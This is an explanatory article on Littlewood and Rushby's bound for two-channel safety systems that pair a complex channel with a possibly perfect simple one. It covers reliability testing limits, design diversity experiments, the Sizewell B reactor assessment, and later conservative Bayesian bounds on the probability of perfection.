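# Bev Littlewood and John Rushby on two-channel systems with one "possibly perfect" channel

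## Why testing and duplicate software cannot establish very high reliability

Bev Littlewood, of the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, used statistics to study how often a program will fail in use and how much evidence an assessor needs to support such an estimate. John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International in Menlo Park, California, worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a design meets its specification. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby considered safety systems that pair a complex device with a very simple one. They showed that the chance of the pair failing is at most the complex device's chance of failure multiplied by the probability that the simple device is imperfect.

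Engineers may well build software that almost never fails, but someone has to decide whether to believe that before the software goes into service. Littlewood and Rushby's result addresses the difficulty of finding evidence for that decision. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody would expect one during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually translate this as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour. By the mid-1990s, researchers had good reasons to think that engineers could not support such a figure by testing the software for long enough or by installing two different programs so that each covers for the other.

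### The terms

A reactor protection system rarely has to act. Each event that requires it to, such as a dangerous rise in temperature, is a *demand*, and the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly selected demand in operation. In a *1-out-of-2 system*, either of two channels can bring the plant to a safe state on its own, so the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Littlewood and Rushby consider a system in which channel A has many functions and is too complex to be presumed free of faults, so its developers claim only a low pfd. Channel B does very little, and is simple enough that its developers could plausibly claim it has no faults.

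*Perfection* means that a channel will never suffer a critical failure from a design fault, however long it is used. Perfection is narrower than correctness, which engineers judge against detailed requirements, because a perfect channel could still breach a requirement harmlessly. The definition also doesn't cover hardware wearing out. The *probability of non-perfection* (pnp) is the probability that a channel is not perfect. A finished program either has a dangerous fault or has none, so Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of it as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced. The pnp is then the chance of drawing an imperfect one.

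Both quantities describe *aleatory uncertainty*, the chance in the world that remains even for someone who knows the relevant probabilities. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, a person who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. *Epistemic uncertainty* is an assessor's uncertainty about what the probabilities are, such as doubt about whether a real coin is biased. Many tosses will reduce that doubt, but the next toss will remain unpredictable. An assessor can likewise be unsure of a channel's pfd, and the natural way to find out is to test the channel.

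### What testing can show

Suppose a system's pfd is exactly 10⁻³. Its chance of handling n separate demands without failing is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 1% when n reaches 4,603. A higher pfd would make that chance even smaller. So an assessor who sees no failure in 4,603 demands can claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility that volunteered to put a reactor's software-based protection system through 5,000 simulated demands, separately from the licensing process. The parties had to agree that the simulator produced demands in the same proportions as real operation, and that they could tell a correct response from an incorrect one. A failure would have made the test longer. Under the paper's proposed rule, a system that fails on its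 1,000th demand must, after repair, complete another 5,635 without failing. A target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand requires about 46,000 demands with no failures from the start, and Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit of such testing at about 10⁻⁴.

Flight-control software runs continuously, so its testers count hours of operation. With a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires t = 4.6/λ failure-free hours. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of one failure per 10,000 hours, a rate that takes about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate, or a little over five years. A rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

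In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for a practical way to measure very high reliability and found none. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They also tried reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as its bugs are removed. When they fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, they found that one program would need 23 bugs removed, and that finding the last of these would alone take about 340,000 years.

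Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, a colleague at City University, reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor revises a prior belief as evidence arrives. They found that even an assessor with other grounds for confidence learns very little about a long future from a short run without failures. In the simplest case, the assessor begins with no view and treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands succeed, the odds that the next n will all succeed are only about even.

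Software this reliable may still exist. Littlewood and colleagues cite measurements on some control and monitoring systems that found a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ potentially safety-related failures per hour. But those figures came from extensive use, and a regulator has to decide before a system goes into use.

### Two programs in place of one

If programs failed independently, using two of them together would overcome this limit. Two programs with pfds of 10⁻³ would fail together once in a million demands, and 4,603 failure-free demands for each would be enough to support the individual figures. Hardware engineers have long reasoned this way about components that wear out. Exact copies of a program don't help, because they have the same faults and fail on the same inputs. Advocates of *N-version programming* therefore asked separate teams to write programs from the same specification, hoping they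 would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that hope. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth program, which had already passed several million tests in an earlier study.

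Individually, the programs were good: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 handled more than 99.9% of the cases correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent (calculated from the test statistic in the paper). On two cases, eight programs failed. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 degrees or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

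Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that some critics objected to the use of students. Bishop also points out that the launch problem joins many conditions with a logical OR, which hides a wrongly computed condition unless all the others are false. Since every version receives the same inputs, hidden errors in different versions tend to be exposed at the same time. Bishop calculates that this could raise the rate of coincident failures ten- or a hundredfold, which would make the experiment something of a worst case. However, failures were still dependent on problems with little scope for such masking. In a later NASA experiment on inertial guidance, the average group of three voting programs had a failure rate only four times lower than a single program's.

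Knight and Leveson's own programs did better than a fourfold gain. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the average two-out-of-three voting system that could be built from the 27 programs was ten times as reliable as the average single program, though some of these systems were considerably worse than some of the single programs. A manager can use this average when choosing how to build a system, but an assessor cannot use it to put a number on the reliability of one particular system.

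Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They imagined drawing a program at random from all those that developers might write for a task, and defined the *difficulty* θ(x) of a demand x as the chance that such a program fails on it. On any given demand, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But when the demand isn't known in advance, one program's failure means the demand is probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. Over all demands, the chance that both fail equals the square of the single-program probability of failure on demand (pfd) plus the variance of θ, so the programs fail independently only if every demand is equally difficult.

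In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by two different methods, A and B, which may find different demands hard. The formula becomes:

system pfd = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive when demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose 99% of demands are easy, and no program fails on them, while the other 1% are hard, and each program fails on a hard demand with probability 0.1. Each program's pfd is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³, and multiplying the two pfds gives 10⁻⁶ for the pair. But both programs fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times as often. The covariance accounts for 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ of this. Suppose instead that a different 1% of demands is hard for each program, with no overlap. Each pfd is still 10⁻³, but the covariance is −10⁻⁶ and the two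 programs never fail together.

Testing the programs one at a time would not distinguish these two situations. An assessor would need the covariance to tell them apart, and estimating it takes many programs written by each method, which no real project has. Testing the pair as a unit would again take impossibly long, and Butler and Finelli show that it can also mislead. If three versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour voted on the output and failed independently, coincident failures would occur at a rate of a few in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate of coincident failure were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would most likely produce none, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would credit the system with a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one.

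### Sizewell B

The 2012 paper grew out of one author's involvement, in the early 1990s, in assessing the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. That system is a 1-out-of-2 pair, meaning either part can shut the reactor down. The Primary Protection System runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own spare components, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults. Its original target was a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but the regulator accepted 10⁻³ after a study of the plant's overall risk found this tolerable. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software to work.

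The primary and secondary systems together had to reach a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, describes how the assessment seems to have reached this figure. The evidence supported a pfd of 10⁻³ for the primary system. The secondary system was so simple that a claim of 10⁻⁴ for it looked very pessimistic. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁻⁷. Nobody could assume that the systems would fail independently, but the pessimism about the secondary system was supposed to make up for any dependence between them.

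Littlewood objected that this trades off two different things. Pessimism about one channel can compensate for dependence between the channels only if someone knows, or can at least limit, how much dependence there is. The objection applies even if the secondary system is far better than claimed. Suppose its true pfd were 10⁻⁶, a hundred times better than the claimed 10⁻⁴. If all its failures occurred on demands that also defeated the primary system, both would fail on 10⁻⁶ of demands, ten times the permitted rate.

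Littlewood proposed claiming instead that the simple system might have no design faults at all. This is logically the stronger claim, since a system that never fails also meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Yet Littlewood remarked that one might believe a claim of a zero failure rate and never believe a claim of 10⁻⁹, and repeated the point in a 2002 talk, *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*. Someone who claims 10⁻⁹ concedes that the program has faults, presumably because it is too complex for anyone to rule them out, but asserts that they will almost never cause a failure. Only an impractical amount of testing could support that assertion. A claim of zero can instead rest on a logical argument that combines a very simple design, a formal specification of what the system must do, and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. A regulator might accept such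 an argument with high confidence but not with certainty, so Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability to the system being perfect.

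## Why the two probabilities can be multiplied, and what doubt does to the result

In 2000 Littlewood combined channel A's pfd with channel B's probability of non-perfection (pnp) by multiplying them. A pfd of 10⁻³ for a primary system like Sizewell B's, and a probability of 10⁻⁴ that the secondary system was imperfect, gave the required 10⁻⁷. Multiplying is valid if the primary system's failures are independent of the secondary system's imperfection, which Littlewood assumed because it was plausible. Two programs tend to fail on the same hard demands, but a failure of the primary system has only a tenuous connection with a mistake in the proof of the secondary one. Assessors who doubted this independence could make a pessimistic estimate of how often the primary system would fail if the secondary one were imperfect.

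Twelve years later, Littlewood and Rushby replaced the assumption with a derivation.

### Four cases

Suppose the assessor knows the exact values of pA, the pfd of channel A, and pB, the pnp of channel B. A either succeeds or fails on a randomly selected demand, and B is either perfect or imperfect.

| Channel A | Channel B | Can the system fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| succeeds | perfect | no |
| succeeds | imperfect | no, because A acts |
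| fails | perfect | no, because B acts |
| fails | imperfect | yes, if B fails too |

Only the last case matters. The system's pfd is the probability of that case, multiplied by the chance that an imperfect B fails on a demand that has defeated A. Nobody knows that chance, so Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1, the highest value it could have. In effect, they treat an imperfect B as worthless. This leaves

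system pfd ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

The last factor is pB. The one before it would be hard to find if B's imperfection gave any information about how A will handle this demand. But the assessor already knows pA, and A fails on that fraction of demands whatever B is like. So

system pfd ≤ pA × pB

The failure probabilities of two fallible programs can't simply be multiplied, because the programs may tend to fail on the same demands. An imperfect B may well fail on the demands that are hard for A, but the bound already assumes that it fails on every demand that A fails on, so dependence can't make the result worse. The bound may, however, be much too high. If an imperfect B failed on only one in a hundred of the demands that defeat A, the true pfd would be a hundredth of pA × pB.

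### What perfection has to mean

The third row of the table drops out because a perfect B cannot fail on any demand. Perfection is also a property of the whole channel, whereas failure can vary from one demand to the next. If the assessor used B's probability of failure instead, learning that A had failed would suggest a hard demand and change the odds that B fails too, so the assessor would again need to know the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby also require perfection to be aleatory, meaning that its probability describes chance in the world.

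Littlewood and Rushby use this to explain why "has a valid proof of correctness" cannot take the place of perfection. A proof covers every demand, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification omits a dangerous condition, a program with a valid proof can still fail under that condition, and the third row no longer drops out. The assessor would also need a probability that the specification is right, and more investigation could reduce that uncertainty. A proof is therefore evidence to use in estimating pB.

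Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the independence using two urns. One contains every possible demand, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains every program that B's development process could produce, with a black ball for each program that is not perfect. (Their proof uses a slightly weaker property than perfection, but the reasoning is the same.) The demand drawn from one urn does not affect which program is drawn from the other, so the probability of drawing two black balls is the product of the separate probabilities.

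Zhao and colleagues call this independence an assumption, while Littlewood and Rushby say they have shown it. The difference is small, because independence follows once pA is known, provided the demands a plant meets don't depend on which B it has installed. Zhao and colleagues add that demands must be separate events. For a reactor, a demand lasts from the first departure from safe operation until shutdown, so one cycle of the control program would not count as a demand. Months may pass between one demand and the next.

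### One program or many

The second urn raises a difficulty, because a plant installs only one program, while the pnp is a proportion among many programs, most of which don't exist. A pfd also refers to an imaginary experiment, an endless sequence of demands. But testers can sample thousands of demands, whereas they will usually see only one program from B's urn.

If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², their product, 10⁻⁵, is an average over many imagined plants. In 99 out of 100 of them, B is perfect and the system never fails from a design fault. In the remaining one, the system's pfd may be as high as 10⁻³. No plant need have a pfd near 10⁻⁵. Zhao's City University thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes between the average over a population of systems, which Littlewood and Rushby's model describes, and the reliability of the particular software being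 assessed, which assessors usually want to know.

The multiplication still works for a single program if pB is the assessor's degree of belief that this particular B is imperfect. With pA known, the assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand is at most pA × pB. However, pB then no longer describes chance in the world, and the product is misleading over a long period. A system whose pfd really was 10⁻⁵ would have only a 37% chance of handling 100,000 demands without failing. The pair in the example has at least a 99% chance, because that is the probability that B is perfect.

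### Linked beliefs

In practice nobody knows pA or pB. An assessor has beliefs about both, and needs the average of pA × pB over those beliefs. If the beliefs are independent, this equals PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessor's averages for pA and pB. Littlewood and Rushby accept that the beliefs will often be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose some confidence in B as well.

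In a made-up example, an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the requirements for both channels omit some dangerous condition. If they do, A's pfd is 10⁻³ and B is certainly imperfect. If they don't, A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and B's pnp is 10⁻³. The separate averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 1.1 × 10⁻² for B, and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. But the true average of the product is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the requirements omit a dangerous condition.

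Littlewood and Rushby argue that common-cause faults are the only sound reason for such a link. These include mistakes in shared requirements, and faults in shared sensors or in any mechanism that coordinates the channels. They reject the difficulty of particular demands as a reason because, even if an assessor notices that A does badly on certain kinds of demand, a machine-checked proof about B is equally credible for every kind. Zhao and colleagues consider the difficulty of the whole problem instead. A failure of A may be evidence that the problem is hard, which would make it more likely that B's developers went wrong too. Littlewood co-wrote both papers, and the later view is more convincing, because a hard problem could raise both A's pfd and B's pnp without the channels having any fault in common.

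To deal with the link, Littlewood and Rushby introduce an allowance, C. This is the assessor's probability that a common-cause fault exists, and they assume that any such fault makes A fail on every demand and makes B certainly imperfect. If C accounts for all of the link, the remaining beliefs are independent, and

probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are now the averages that apply if there is no common-cause fault.

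They warn that this may be very conservative. In the made-up example, C would be 0.01 and the bound would be a thousand times the true figure, because a fault that affects one demand in a thousand counts as if it affected them all. The assessor could instead set C to the probability of failure that the doubt contributes, which is 10⁻⁵ (a 1% chance of the fault multiplied by the one demand in a thousand that it affects). The bound would then be almost exact. A value as small as 10⁻⁵ is also easier to believe when C is defined this way. Assessors could rarely be 99.999% sure that a set of requirements omits nothing dangerous, but they might well accept that such omissions cause no more than one failure in 100,000 demands.

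### Claim limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expresses its own limit in failures per demand. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) says that a claim about common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. A complex or novel system may need a figure of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, though ONR would consider a strong case for a better number in exceptional circumstances. ONR's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets 10⁻⁴ as the best probability of failure on demand that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. The 2026 draft revision of the 2014 document gives no number in its principle on common-cause failure, but still says that such failures limit reliability however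 many redundant parts a system has.

Littlewood and Rushby thought that assessors could plausibly put C, the probability of common-cause failure, as low as 10⁻⁷ for a 1-out-of-2 system. The two channels share little or no machinery, and the requirements they have in common are the critical safety requirements that the safety case depends on. But C also has to account for any link between the assessor's beliefs, so they borrowed the idea of a claim limit and suggested 10⁻⁵, though the mathematics does not guarantee that this is enough.

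Their worked example combines that value with a PA of 10⁻³ and a PB of 10⁻², which they chose to be very cautious because nobody had experience of assessing such a probability:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

Half of this total is C, which improving the channels does not reduce. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, does the same sum with a PB of 10⁻³ and still gets about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With PA and PB both at 10⁻⁴, their product falls a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the total only halves. The 10⁻⁷ required at Sizewell B could not be met even if B were certain to be perfect in the absence of a common-cause fault.

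Littlewood and Rushby offer two interpretations of this cap. It may be a warning to treat claims of extremely high reliability with scepticism, especially when they depend on a tiny probability of common-cause failure. Or their method may be too crude for such systems, because C combines real common-cause failures, which may be very rare, with the link between an assessor's beliefs. Under the second interpretation, a better mathematical treatment of linked beliefs might help, but it would not remove ONR's limit, which applies to common-cause failures themselves.

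### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) looked for results that need neither C nor any statement about how the beliefs are linked. The assessor only has to make a claim about each channel and state how much they doubt each claim.

An assessor who is unsure of both claims can multiply the claimed bounds and add the probabilities that each claim is false. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻⁴. If both claims are true, the product of the two quantities is below 10⁻⁸, and so is the system's pfd. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the doubts are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

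An assessor with several claims about each channel can derive a stronger claim about the system with less confidence, or a weaker claim with more. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 99% confident that it is below 10⁻³. The assessor is also 95% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻² and 99.9% confident that it is below 10⁻¹. Combining the stronger claims gives 90% confidence that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷, and combining the weaker ones gives 98.9% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁴.

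Overlap between the doubts lowers the total doubt. If both doubts in the 85% example came from the same worry about requirements, the total could be as low as 10%. It is the full 15% only if the assessor is sure that no more than one of the claims is wrong.

The 85% refers to the average over programs that B's process might produce. A shorter argument gives a stronger result for the one B that a plant has installed. Someone who is 90% confident that the pnp is below 10⁻⁴ should be at least 89.99% confident that this B is perfect, in which case the system's pfd is zero. This conclusion needs no evidence about A, but that evidence matters if B is imperfect, because A's pfd then limits how often the system can fail.

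### Bounds on the average

A confidence bound doesn't limit how bad the system may be if a claim is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is an average over the assessor's beliefs, and it is highest when the doubts about the two channels overlap. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻². Adding the doubts gives 90% confidence that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷. But these beliefs allow both claims to be wrong together, with A failing on every demand and B certain to be imperfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the best guaranteed bound on the average is then about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. This worst case is the same as Littlewood and Rushby's common-cause fault, with C equal to the whole 5% doubt.

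The bound is much lower if the assessor can rule out extreme values. Littlewood and Povyakalo suppose that the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is at most 10⁻³ and B's pnp is at most 10⁻¹. Their formula then gives an upper bound of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ on the average. The accepted manuscript gives 10⁻⁵ because one term in the sum has 10⁻⁴ where the formula requires 10⁻⁶. Zhao and colleagues later obtained 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ for a slightly different version of the example.

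Another bound uses the spread of the assessor's beliefs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products,

average of (pA × pB) ≤ √(PA² + variance of pA) × √(PB² + variance of pB)

where PA and PB are the assessor's overall averages. Littlewood and Povyakalo try this on a pair of smooth distributions with averages of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.7 × 10⁻³. Independent beliefs would give 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the bound is only slightly higher, at 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. It also copes with the made-up 1% doubt about requirements, where it gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ against a true average of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

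Littlewood and Povyakalo also derive a simpler and slightly looser rule, which is to add one standard deviation to each average before multiplying. They had heard assessors argue that pessimistic figures for the two channels would make up for a link between an assessor's beliefs about them, much as the Sizewell B assessment had relied on pessimism to make up for dependent failures. Such an assessor can use the rule to work out how much pessimism is enough. But the rule requires a standard deviation for B's pnp, and in the example about requirements, almost all of that comes from the 1% chance that B is certain to be imperfect. An assessor who overlooks that possibility will calculate a bound that is far too low.

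## What evidence could support a probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby's bound, like its later versions, requires a value for the probability of non-perfection (pnp). The value they used in their example, 10⁻², was only a cautious guess. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that the earlier results depend on claims about perfection but include no method for an assessor to make them.

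### Simplicity and proof

Besides a very simple design, an assessor would want a machine-checked proof. Because a specification can be wrong, the proof should address the critical claims of the safety case, as Rushby recommends in *What Is S/W Assurance?*

In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) examines how such a proof can mislead. The developers may have misunderstood what the system has to do, which Rushby thinks is the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. But Rushby doesn't count this against formal verification, because the requirements for a small backup channel come directly from the safety case, and an error in them would call the certification of the whole system into question.

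Accident records show that requirements are the weak point. Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Several accidents happened when software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because the requirements held back its ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. A proof would have shown that the software met this requirement. Even a simple requirement can be wrong, so an assessor has to allow for this either in pnp or in C, the allowance for common-cause faults.

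Someone may also translate the requirements into formal language wrongly, or leave something out. If two statements in a specification contradict each other, a prover can derive anything from them, including that the program is safe. The model of the system may be inaccurate, or the proof tool may produce an invalid proof. Rushby proposes relative weights for such flaws, which an assessor could use to choose a probability.

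Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe two ways to base a probability of perfection on experience. A developer could point to similar earlier products that turned out to have no faults, or estimate how many faults a program has before verification and what share of them verification catches. As a made-up example, if such programs start with two faults on average and verification catches 99% of faults, an average of 0.02 faults would remain, so the probability of imperfection (pnp) could be no higher than 0.02.

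A catch rate of 99% is hard to establish, though. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial by a Warwick University group, which used automotive designs containing 48 deliberate errors. One person reviewed the designs by hand, another used a commercial tool, and a third used a formal verification tool made by Tudor's company. All three found the 48 errors, and the formal tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted. But finding all 48 gives 95% confidence only that a method catches at least 94% of errors, and only if the planted errors resemble real ones.

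### Aircraft software and the lifetime of a fleet

Aviation already relies on evidence of this kind. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, sets 69 objectives for software whose failure could be hazardous and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers associate these two categories with failure rates of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, respectively. It's hard to see how two more objectives could make software a hundred times as reliable. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (*Evaluating The Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, 2014) suggest that meeting more objectives instead makes it more likely that the software has no faults.

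To connect this with failure rates, let q be the chance that an imperfect program fails on a demand. A perfect program never fails, so

pfd = pnp × q

P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − pnp) + pnp × (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ 1 − pnp

The survival formula matters more for a fleet because its lower limit, the probability of perfection, does not fall as n grows. Rushby explains the 10⁻⁹ requirement using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which totals about 10⁷ hours. If an aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, each must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected. Successful aircraft types fly far more than this. The A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014, and Rushby and colleagues put its lifetime total at 10⁸ or 10⁹. To have a 99% chance of never failing in 10⁹ flights, software would need a failure probability of about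 10⁻¹¹ per flight. Software that is 99% likely to be perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing over any number of flights.

Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a high probability of perfection would probably not satisfy the public by itself. If software had a 10% chance of being imperfect, and in that case failed on 1% of flights, few people would accept the risk. Regulators would also need evidence that q is low, though it could be much higher than 10⁻⁹.

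Rushby and colleagues argue that early flights can supply this evidence. Suppose software is 90% likely to be perfect and has completed a tenth of its lifetime flights without failure. On the most pessimistic assumption about q, it has about a 93% chance of completing the rest without failure. Nobody could complete that many flights before certification, but a new type enters service with only a few aircraft, so flight tests need to justify confidence only in the first six months. Experience from those months then helps to justify confidence in the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If the software fails, the operators can ground the fleet and fix the software.

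This fits how certification works, but it doesn't justify assigning software that meets DO-178C a probability of perfection such as 0.9 or 0.99. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of seven objectives and estimate how many might ever fail because of flaws in their low-level requirements. But according to Strigini and Povyakalo, people tend to judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Certifiers of critical software rarely get such feedback.

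### Tests without failure

A single critical failure in testing proves that a program is imperfect and ends the claim. Success is harder to interpret. Suppose an assessor starts with a pnp of 0.1 and then sees the channel handle 5,000 demands without failing. A perfect channel was certain to do this, while an imperfect one had a chance of (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰. By Bayes' rule,

new pnp = 0.1 × (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰]

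If a channel has a 0.1 prior probability of being imperfect (pnp), the effect of about 5,000 independent demands without a failure depends on q, the probability that an imperfect channel fails on a given demand. If q is 10⁻³, an imperfect channel had only a 0.7% chance of passing, and pnp falls to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. If q is 10⁻⁷, it had a 99.95% chance, and pnp stays close to 0.1. Failure-free operation is therefore strong evidence against an unreliable channel, but it does little to distinguish a perfect channel from a nearly perfect one.

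Littlewood and Rushby could safely assume that an imperfect channel always fails (q = 1), because that gave the highest possible system pfd. The same assumption would be unsafe here, because a single success would then prove the channel perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore look for the value of q that gives the lowest chance of future success after the tests. They imagine a fleet of cars that has run for a year without a failure of some safety-critical system. If the system had a 50% chance of being perfect at the start, its chance of another year of the same use without a failure is above 80%, whatever q is. If it had a 90% chance of being perfect, its chance of another such year is above 95%.

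The value of q that is worst for predicting future success is not the worst for estimating pnp, so Zhao and colleagues worked out the estimate of pnp separately in 2015. In one of their examples, the assessor thinks the channel is 90% likely to be perfect and 5% likely to have a pfd above 10⁻³. The remaining 5% covers pfds between zero and 10⁻³. In the worst case, these pfds are so close to zero that no amount of testing would reveal a failure, and pnp never falls below about 0.053.

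Stronger assumptions give much better results:

| Assumption about an imperfect channel | pnp after 1,000 failure-free demands | pnp after 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the 5% chance of a pfd above 10⁻³ | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| The same 5% chance, with a smooth distribution in which higher pfds are always less likely | 0.043 | 0.0071 |
| A pfd of at least 10⁻³ for certain | 0.039 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Zhao and colleagues regard the last assumption as unreasonable. The smooth distribution belongs to the Beta family, which they chose for illustration. They believed but could not prove that this distribution was the worst of the single-peaked ones in that family. After 10,000 demands, it gives a pnp about seven times lower than the first assumption does from the same tests. An assessor who wants to use the lower figure has to justify the shape of the distribution.

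Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much this kind of caution can increase the testing required. An assessor who treats every pfd as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that this belief implies for three ranges of pfd, and assumes the worst within each range, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

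They also solve the case in which the software may have no faults. As failure-free demands accumulate, the worst-case chance of surviving a fixed number of future demands approaches 1. But as the number of future demands grows without limit, that chance falls to the lowest probability of perfection that the evidence allows. Confidence that the software will run for a long time without failure therefore still depends on the belief that it is perfect, which is the belief testing strengthens least.

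### Nearly perfect channels

An imperfect channel may be good enough if its pfd is 10⁻⁷. In 2017 Zhao and colleagues called a channel *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is no higher than some small value ε, chosen so that the channel will probably never fail in its working life. A reactor that needs its protection system twice a year makes 100 demands in 50 years, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures.

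If pB now stands for the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect,

system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The ε term isn't multiplied by pA, because the few demands on which a quasi-perfect B fails might all be ones on which A fails too. With an ε of 10⁻⁴ and a small pB, the bound on the system's pfd is about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the 10⁻⁷ required at Sizewell B. To meet that target, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁷.

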